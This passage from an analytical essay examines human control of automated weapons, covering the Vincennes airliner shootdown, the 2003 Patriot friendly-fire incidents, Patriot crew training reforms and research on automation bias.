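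Stress made each of these errors more likely. The crew had never been in combat, and Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, observed that studies of the case had concentrated on stress. But stress alone does not explain why the crew made this particular error.

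Training may have mattered as much. The Vincennes sailed early and missed two of the usual exercises for the Gulf. In one exercise it completed, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic, but sorted friend from enemy mainly by Mode 4 replies, which no airliner can give. An officer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* said training for war with the Soviet Union had left sailors unprepared for a place where attackers and airliners flew in the same airspace.

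### The captain and the official verdict

Other officers thought Rogers had caused much of his own difficulty. *USS Vincennes Case Study* (Evans, 1993) describes an encounter some weeks earlier in which Rogers ordered the Sides to close up behind an Iranian warship. Robert Hattan, then captain of the Sides, protested that this would inflame the situation. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides on 3 July, also said the Vincennes had crowded an Iranian ship that was conducting a legal search. Fogarty recorded that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, but found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly.

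Aggressiveness could explain why the ship was in a gunfight beneath an airway, with so little time to spare. It explains the shot itself less convincingly, because Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and an adviser urging him to do so, but he let the aircraft come about ten miles closer.

The Sides received the same track, and Carlson judged the aircraft harmless. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight. The comparison with the Vincennes is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, which was 18 miles from the Vincennes. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. Rogers therefore did not receive the one well-informed second opinion available.

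The government's first account was wrong in the same ways as the crew's. President Reagan spoke that day of "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been diving, that it was outside its normal air corridor, and that it was flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

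Crowe argued that the errors had probably not changed the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist disagreed about the last report of a rapid descent, which he thought "may have been pivotal". Fogarty also considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in the Gulf was not a threat.

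If Crowe was right, people ashore had largely determined the outcome before take-off. Under their orders, crews presumed that an aircraft from Iran was an enemy until it showed otherwise, and an airliner had few ways to do so. Flight 655's pilot was probably too busy climbing and talking to two control centres to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft it was addressing. Locking on a fire-control radar would not have alerted the pilot, because airliners normally carry no equipment to detect one. The ship's crew could not easily ask air traffic control about the aircraft, because American ships in the Gulf had only one suitable radio each, which was tuned to the distress frequency and could take more than an hour to retune. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

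The Department of Defense cleared Rogers and his crew of negligence, and Crowe assigned principal responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, whose name is redacted in the published papers. In his covering memorandum, the Defense Secretary directed Crist to withdraw the censure.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

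The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to both the Vincennes and the Stark, whose captain had made the opposite mistake of not firing at a real threat. A display that simply made crews slower to fire would have helped the Vincennes but endangered the Stark.

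They describe why the judgement is hard. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 as more of a threat. Officers must weigh other evidence when an aircraft is between those heights, as Flight 655 was when Rogers fired. They have about a dozen variables to consider for each aircraft, many ambiguous and changing, and a crew following several aircraft soon has more information than anyone can remember.

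Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced officers using existing equipment in simulated missions mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later. Investigators and critics have proposed similar errors for the Vincennes, but the officers in the simulations made them without being under fire. Ordinary limits of memory and attention may therefore explain much of what happened, without any unusual breakdown in the Vincennes crew.

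The researchers also studied how officers reached decisions. In 87 percent of the exchanges about what was happening, officers matched events to patterns they already knew, and in 12 percent they constructed an explanation for facts that did not fit a familiar pattern. The new displays had to support both kinds of reasoning, and the designers deliberately left the decision to people.

One panel plotted an aircraft's height against its distance and redrew its past path whenever an officer selected it. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe it. For Flight 655, the plot and arrow would have shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing. The list might have shown how much the identification as an F-14 depended on one transponder reply.

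In the main experiment, eight expert teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, worked through four crowded and ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios in a simulated control room. Every team had its usual displays throughout and the prototype as well in two of the scenarios. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype in 66 percent of checks.

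With the prototype, teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Each team worked both with and without the prototype, so differences in skill between teams cannot easily explain the result. This is good evidence that better displays improve a crew's grasp of events, but weaker evidence that they would prevent another Flight 655, because none of the three measures counts mistaken attacks on harmless aircraft. The experiment tested the panels together, so it could not show which of them helped. The version tested lacked the later model's built-in map and included a panel comparing tracks with known threats, which the officers disliked and the designers dropped.

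The programme's other line of work was team training. In one series of experiments, five-member teams in a simulated Aegis control room practised adapting their decisions and coordination as conditions changed. A related experiment found that training significantly affected team performance, but its results on the effect of stress were inconclusive. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans for a last stage combining the training with the displays.

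It is harder to establish which products of the research reached ships. Bode and Watts, citing a 2017 study by Dirk Maclean, write that the research led to changes in the Aegis displays that removed obvious sources of error, but they do not list the changes. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced trainer they developed as the Navy moved more of its instruction aboard ship. The full prototype still had faults to correct when Schmorrow tested its usability in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Whatever the Navy adopted did not prevent another Aegis cruiser from mistakenly shooting down an American fighter in 2024.

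Rogers had the power to stop the engagement, which is one of the five things that meaningful control requires. The crew had time to read the aircraft's height from a console, but hardly enough to find out whose aircraft it was. They had little independent information, because the ship could not easily reach air traffic control and the captain of the Sides did not share his doubts. The identification supervisor apparently did not realise that his indicator was still receiving signals from the airport. The department cleared the crew and did not hold accountable the officers who had written the "assumed enemy" order.

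## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both mistakes began in the computer, which showed soldiers an incoming missile that did not exist. The soldiers believed it. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, had fired on an aircraft that their computer had tracked correctly. By 2003 the Army had trusted Patriot's automatic mode for twelve years, based on evidence that had little to do with friendly aircraft.

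### From Safeguard to the Scuds

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, in which the computer ran most of the battle once operators gave permission to begin. Hawley, who learned of the connection from one of the contractor's engineers, considers this a reasonable design for defending against the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little else flies there, so an object falling on a ballistic path was very probably a warhead. Letting one through would have been so disastrous that commanders could accept a high risk of firing at the wrong thing.

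Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, helicopters and returning friendly jets. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle" in that airspace because it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The computer has to assign each track a category, even when a person with enough time and outside information might wait to see what the track does next. Hawley worked on studies of Patriot for the Army from the late 1970s until 1984. They suggested that automatic mode, which some officers then wanted to make the normal way of fighting, was unsuitable against aircraft, in line with the Army's early guidance.

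The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind. Upgrades from 1988 onwards had given Patriot a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. According to MIT Technology Review, President George H. W. Bush told employees of Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News Clone) reports that Congress's auditors later credited it with no more than four of 47. The dispute lasted for years, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the two official Army studies and a rival analysis by two MIT scientists.

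Neither figure measured the danger to friendly aircraft. A battery could hit every Scud and still run software that would misclassify a fighter as a missile. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft. He thinks the Army's self-congratulation turned into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the problems that research on automation had already identified. He also raised them with the people developing the system and its training, without success.

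More direct warnings came later. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, and an exercise in April 2002 produced more simulated attacks on friendly forces. A military spokesperson confirmed both to the Arms Control Association, which reported them in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. defense secretary. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

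On the night of 22 March, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account of what followed, summarising the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

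The second Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery picked it up. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

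The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the types Iraq was known to have.

The missing IFF reply was also one of the criteria for classifying the track as a missile. The board concluded that a valid reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented that classification. The missing reply must have looked to the crew like confirmation that the track was a missile, but the computer had already used it to classify the track, so it was not independent evidence.

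The board found that the Tornado's transponder had a fault unknown to its crew. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew could not follow the procedures for returning with a failed transponder because they did not know it had failed.

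The battery's equipment for querying Mode 4 worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although loading the codes would not have saved this aircraft if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

Better communications might have prevented the shootdown. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT engineering thesis on the case, similarly found that the battery depended on a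 single source of identification and had nothing else in place to correct the error when that source failed.

A person decided to fire, and had more time than many air defence engagements allow. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The crew also believed that a missile was about to hit them, so waiting looked dangerous.

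Accounts of the crew's competence differ. The board called them fully trained. A British press report from May 2004, preserved in the AI Incident Database, called them inexperienced. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on meaningful human control, writes in *Army of None* that a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision. These descriptions are compatible if "fully trained" means that the soldiers had completed the Army's course.

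### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. According to Hawley, units put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, with its computer tracking and choosing targets, but could not launch until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Allied pilots had come to fear Patriot. According to a history by Benjamin Lambeth quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, when its radar locked on to them, some released chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and asked airborne controllers to have the battery break the lock. Within two days of the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar, believing that a hostile radar had targeted him. The strike damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

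On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, later published a summary of its investigation, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described what happened. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the flight path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing, and operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same missile.

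The command centre ordered the threatened battery to launch status, and two missiles launched. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen them launch, and he tried to evade them. Navy officials told his father that the missiles hit his aircraft in less than ten seconds. The other F/A-18 returned safely.

Hawley writes instead that electromagnetic interference, not the aircraft, produced the false ballistic-missile track, and that the interceptor flew towards a target that was not there. The PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile, switches on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found White's jet. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

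If he is right, a working transponder would have given White little protection, because the software had not attached the false track to his aircraft. The agreement between the batteries was also much weaker evidence than it seemed, since two radars can report the same track because both detect the same missile or because the same interference affects both. Central Command did not explain why the batteries made the same mistake, so its summary does not rule out Hawley's version.

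The second difference concerns the order. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer supervising fire at the battalion, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant for them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become available fired.

### Why the launcher safeguard failed

Standby had reversed the usual effect of doing nothing in automatic mode. With the launchers on standby, the system could not fire until someone acted, which made the launcher order a form of approval. The meaning of that order depended on a different setting:

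| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The operator must still authorise the shot |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires at an eligible target unless someone stops it |

The director seems to have had the upper row in mind while the batteries were operating in the lower one. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Human-factors specialists call this a mode error, in which a person gives a command that would be correct in one mode while the machine is in another. The director was also in a different cabin from the crews whose consoles were in automatic mode. The soldiers at the threatened battery believed the missile was heading towards them, so they had little reason to question the order.

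The standby arrangement therefore gave the director a real veto for as long as the launchers stayed on standby. He lost it when he ordered them readied, not realising that this order would also release the missile. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode first would have let him ready the launchers without authorising them to fire.

A similar safeguard can work when its users understand it. Warships with Aegis have a key called the fire inhibit switch, which physically cuts off the launch signal. Scharre watched a Navy team demonstrate it in a simulator. The team put Aegis in its most automatic setting but left the key at red, so nothing could fire. When the captain ordered the key to green, the system launched within seconds, and a sailor then turned the key back. Turning the key to green had the same effect as readying a Patriot launcher in automatic mode, but everyone in the room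 knew that it would release a missile. A rehearsed demonstration is much easier than combat at night in Iraq, but it suggests that the idea behind the Patriot standby arrangement was sound. But the Army had improvised that arrangement during a war, and the person using it needed to know the state of equipment he was not operating.

The crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so there was still a last chance after launch. An Army board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand from a general. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. If White's father was correctly informed, an officer who had not meant to fire had about ten seconds to notice the launch, understand why it had happened, realise that the track was false and order the missile destroyed.

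### Where the inquiries put the blame

Central Command investigated both shootdowns. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the Tornado's transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, without negligence. It was more critical of the F/A-18 shootdown, stating that soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it did not say how. A spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand that the Army board had recommended apparently went no further.

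The official and expert accounts divide the fault as follows:

| Account | Machine | Crew | Command and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| British board (Tornado only) | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad; Tornado's IFF faulty | Followed the rules | Weak rules of engagement; training to fire early; poor communications and route planning |
| Central Command | Tornado's IFF faulty; false missile identification in the F/A-18 case unexplained | No negligence over the Tornado; broke a procedure over the F/A-18 | No fault named in the published accounts |
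| Defense Science Board | IFF unreliable; software and displays unsuited to the war | No individual blamed | Operators taught to trust the software; batteries poorly connected |
| Hawley | Brittle logic; automatic mode nearly all-or-nothing | Did what they had been trained to do | The Army ignored research and its own experience |

The main disagreement over the Tornado is how much weight to give the failure of its transponder. Central Command gave it the most weight. The British board listed it among eight groups of contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The British view is more persuasive because the failure was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 identification had performed badly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. If planners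 know that friendly aircraft sometimes fail to answer, they should not let the lack of an answer count towards classifying an aircraft as a missile.

Responsibility for the approach to the air base is less clear. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated an early report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait. The British board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights, and criticised the planners instead. If the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach, the procedures might have sent the aircraft another way.

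*Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a paper from the U.S. Army's air defence school, supports the emphasis on command. It reported that soldiers had minimal general knowledge of Patriot's initialisation settings and how these affected the air battle. Units had worked out "on the fly" how to fit their defences together with those of other battalions. Patriot sites around the region had also seen anomalies but had not told one another about them, so a crew seeing a fault for the first time could not know that other crews had already met it. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

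Scharre draws attention to who wrote the classification rules. On an Aegis ship, officers can write and test instructions for a particular deployment, which the captain then approves. Patriot crews in 2003 had a handful of modes, whose logic designers had set years earlier. The crew facing the Tornado were in effect applying the designers' judgement about what an anti-radiation missile looks like, and may not have known how broad the criteria were. Bode and Watts argue that meaningful human control requires a working knowledge of such weaknesses, including problems with track classification. The crew could have made better use of the minute they had if they had known that an aircraft descending to land could meet the computer's criteria for a missile.

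The crews still bear some responsibility. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, and the tactical director gave an order without checking its consequences. But a different crew with the same training, settings and communications might easily have done the same, which is a good reason to put most of the responsibility on the organisation that supplied all three. The Defense Science Board was more cautious than Hawley about causes, because the data were often too thin to establish exactly what had failed. It still recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley later doubted how well people could perform that role, even with training.

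### Two wrong shots in eleven

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives Hawley's figure of two mistaken engagements out of 11, or 18 percent. (He counts all 11 as ballistic-missile engagements, although the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.)

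Eleven engagements are too few to support a reliable error rate. Even if they were independent samples, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent, and they were not fully independent because the Army changed its procedures after the first mistake. The figures also leave out any false tracks that crews noticed and refused to engage, so they do not measure how often operators corrected the machine.

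The risk looks much smaller when set against the traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,500. Both figures are correct, and the link between them explains why automatic operation suited this war so badly. Let *N* be the number of friendly flights, *e* the share that a battery wrongly engages, and *T* the number of real threats it engages. The share of engagements that are mistaken is then

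*N* × *e* / (*N* × *e* + *T*).

In 2003 *N* × *e* was 2 and *T* was 9, so 18 percent of engagements were mistakes. If Patriot had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles, with the same software and the same friendly traffic, two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 percent of engagements. Even if a classifier is wrong about very few aircraft, a large share of its targets can be false when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

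The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures might lead to a shootdown. The Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. The Army had trained its crews for such attacks, but in 2003 they faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

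### The Air Force takes the decision

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically permitted it. Air commanders were already responsible for the tactical control of air defences, but the earlier self-defence rule had let a battery with poor communications act alone, as one did when it shot down the Tornado.

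This protected pilots by moving the decision to people who were better placed to know where friendly aircraft were. They might recognise that an apparent anti-radiation missile was a Tornado on its way home. They had less to add when the apparent threat was a ballistic missile. The Army's air defence school thought Patriot would probably be the only system in Kuwait to detect short-range ballistic missiles, so a distant controller would often have been deciding from the battery's own data, after a delay. The controller could still have checked whether friendly aircraft were nearby, which was the danger in White's case.

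Hawley considers the delay prohibitive. There is often too little time to ask permission before engaging a ballistic missile, so in his view the decision effectively took Patriot out of action. The coalition suffered no harm from the decision because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, and no battery launched again during the campaign. As Hawley says, this was luck, so the outcome cannot be used to estimate how many people the restriction might have left unprotected.

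## Whether training can produce effective supervisors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the U.S. Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how a Patriot crew could be alert at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane had read the inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns and worried about what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation".

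His question went to the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley led the work. Through the summer and autumn of 2004, his team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They ran no experiment, so they could describe what the crews lacked but not show how much it would have helped.

### What the researchers recommended

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) sets out two recommendations the team made to Vane in October 2004. The first was that the Army should re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the computer, made the firing decisions. The second was that it should develop much more expert crews.

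The second recommendation echoed the Army's own board of inquiry, which had objected to giving such a lethal system to crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board said training consisted of "rote drills". The Army taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, as a fixed sequence of steps. Its evaluations then tested the same steps, so a crew that had mastered the drill looked ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people at the most important consoles, and after the 1991 Gulf War it had reduced its crews' experience and training.

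Hawley had written a warning paper in 1992, and he gave a copy to the officer who had led the inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) published a version of it as *The Human Side of Automation*.

The team's main report on training, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long people took to qualify for similar jobs:

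| Job | Time to qualify | How the time was spent |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officer | About 8 months | About four months on a Patriot course, then as little as four months on the job |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months on the job |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with supervised service, starting in the enlisted operator's job |
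| U.S. air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years as an apprentice |

They also cited an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. Both numbers depend on what counts as an expert, and neither comes from air defence. The Israeli total includes general officer training, and the report did not compare how often American and Israeli crews made mistakes. The table is therefore weak evidence that 31 months is the right length, but better evidence that the Army relied on a short course to prepare people for work that other organisations treated as a profession.

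Hawley and colleagues wanted trainees to practise under an expert who explained why each decision was good or bad, not just to spend more hours on the same training. Much of the training they saw in units was closer to free play, in which a crew ran through a scenario without close supervision. Scenarios also became less useful with reuse, because after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognised the scenario and played to beat it.

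For the same reason, the Army could not solve the problem by adding a false missile track like those of 2003 to its exercises, because crews would come to expect it and treat it as routine. Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to learn how reliable the system was, what caused its errors and when they were likely, so that crews could recognise cases they had not been shown.

They also wanted people to stay in the job. A Patriot operator who had finally become good at fighting air battles was likely to be posted elsewhere. Army aviation offered a model, because its warrant officers remain pilots throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff work and command.

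### What the Army adopted

The first test of the reforms came quickly, in 2005 and 2006, when a unit prepared to try out software meant to correct faults that the war had exposed. The unit also tried a battalion-level fire coordination centre, similar to the control room of an Aegis ship, on the theory that two people in a van could no longer manage the battle alone. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the unit completed its training events but did not reach the performance goals.

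During the test, crews again mistakenly engaged simulated friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to these mistakes, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still frequent. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not show how much of this was due to the software, the new centre or the training. The Army's evaluators did conclude that using the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the human problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

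By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system was sometimes wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors encouraged trainees to question the computer's classification of a track and showed them how to query the system for evidence for or against it.

But courses were not substantially longer, and operators still did not stay at the console long enough to become truly proficient. Tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when something unexpected happened. The Army had adopted the changes it could add to existing courses and procedures, but not those that would have required reorganising soldiers' careers.

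Teaching crews to query the system is useful because a query can reveal that a track's speed or path fits its label poorly. It helps less when the query returns information the computer has already used to classify the track, such as the Tornado's missing IFF reply.

The Army's researchers kept looking for inexpensive ways to teach judgement. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) built a desktop program around an invented air defence mission in the south-eastern United States. It presented events that forced a decision and then gave feedback, without simulating any classified feature of Patriot. Soldiers at Fort Bragg rated their own understanding before and after using it, and their ratings rose by a statistically significant amount in six of 11 areas. The soldiers felt more capable, but self-ratings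 don't measure whether they would stop more wrong shots. Still, the program suggests that units could practise some of the reasoning without an expensive simulator.

### Crews and workload up to 2026

Two years later, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Operators typically worked 12 to 24 hours at a stretch in a theatre of operations but seldom did at home, so they had little chance to practise staying alert before deploying.

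Demand for these crews then grew. *Ukraine, Mideast conflicts place renewed pressure on Patriot units* (Judson, December 2023) reported a new strain on the force, and the war with Iran in 2026 added to it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* described the Army's air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Working To Better Protect Its Air Defenses* reported that soldiers and their systems had come under attack. Little is publicly known about how long the crews in that war had trained or how many hours they spent on watch.

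In June 2026, *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Army also planned a new specialty, "systems repairer", for Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights. The specialty draws on the two existing Patriot specialties, and the Army hoped to find about 300 soldiers for it before an October launch. If these soldiers take over most of the maintenance, the operators' course could spend more time on air battles, which would address one of the complaints Hawley and colleagues made in 2006. If the Army instead expects the same people to operate and repair two systems, they will have even less time for each.

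Every new unit also competes with the schools for experts who would otherwise be teaching. In October 2026, the Army activated a battalion on Guam that will run Patriot, THAAD and drones (Slayton, 2026, *Army activates new air defense unit in Guam*).

Combat gives crews practice that no course can match, but most of it will be in shooting down real missiles. The Army found between 1991 and 2003 that this experience reveals little about how the system treats friendly aircraft.

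### Trusting too much and trusting too little

A supervisor can accept a wrong recommendation, as happened when the airmen were killed in 2003, or reject a right one, which could kill the people beneath a ballistic missile. Hawley warns of the second mistake in saturation attacks, when operators who insist on checking everything may be overwhelmed. Hawley and Mares say that crews must keep to a fine line between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

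Psychologists have studied both errors for decades, although mostly with volunteers who had never operated a weapon. In Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, observers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour, which became the basic finding about vigilance. A Patriot operator has more to do than Mackworth's observers did, so the size of the decline may differ, but the operator's duty period can be six to 12 times as long.

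Experience of failures affects how closely people watch a machine. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had lay volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, volunteers caught the failures efficiently in both conditions. Workload therefore seems to explain part of what looks like blind trust, because people with several tasks stop checking whatever has not recently gone wrong.

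In 2006, Hawley and colleagues cited similar findings that the more reliable an aid is, the more harm it does when it fails, and that people check the underlying information less carefully when the machine presents them with a decision. They also cited a finding that users can cope with an imperfect aid if someone tells them beforehand how and why it goes wrong, but that an aid less than about 75 percent reliable was worse than none. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, warned in 2004 that time pressure can make automation bias worse, because people who have a computer's answer tend not to look for evidence against it.

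Accountability can reduce automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. The effect probably depends on what people must answer for. If an army investigates every mistaken shot but no mistaken refusal to fire, its operators have a reason to hold fire. Praising only interceptions would encourage them to shoot.

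An automated aid can also display a confidence level for each judgement. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested this on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated confidence level for each diagnosis. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to try a different response when their first did not work. This evidence is unusually relevant because the pilots were trained professionals. For the same method to help a Patriot crew, the displayed confidence would have to fall when the software was likely to be wrong, because high confidence in a wrong classification would make the operator more certain of it.

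*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports the experiment closest in subject to air defence, though the participants were members of the public. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their reliance on the advice.

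The study measured general knowledge of AI rather than knowledge of one weapon's faults, and none of its participants would be blamed for a pilot's death, so it does not establish that a short course is worse than none. Its sample is large enough to show a pattern among lay people, but we cannot infer from it how a crew with several years at the console would behave.

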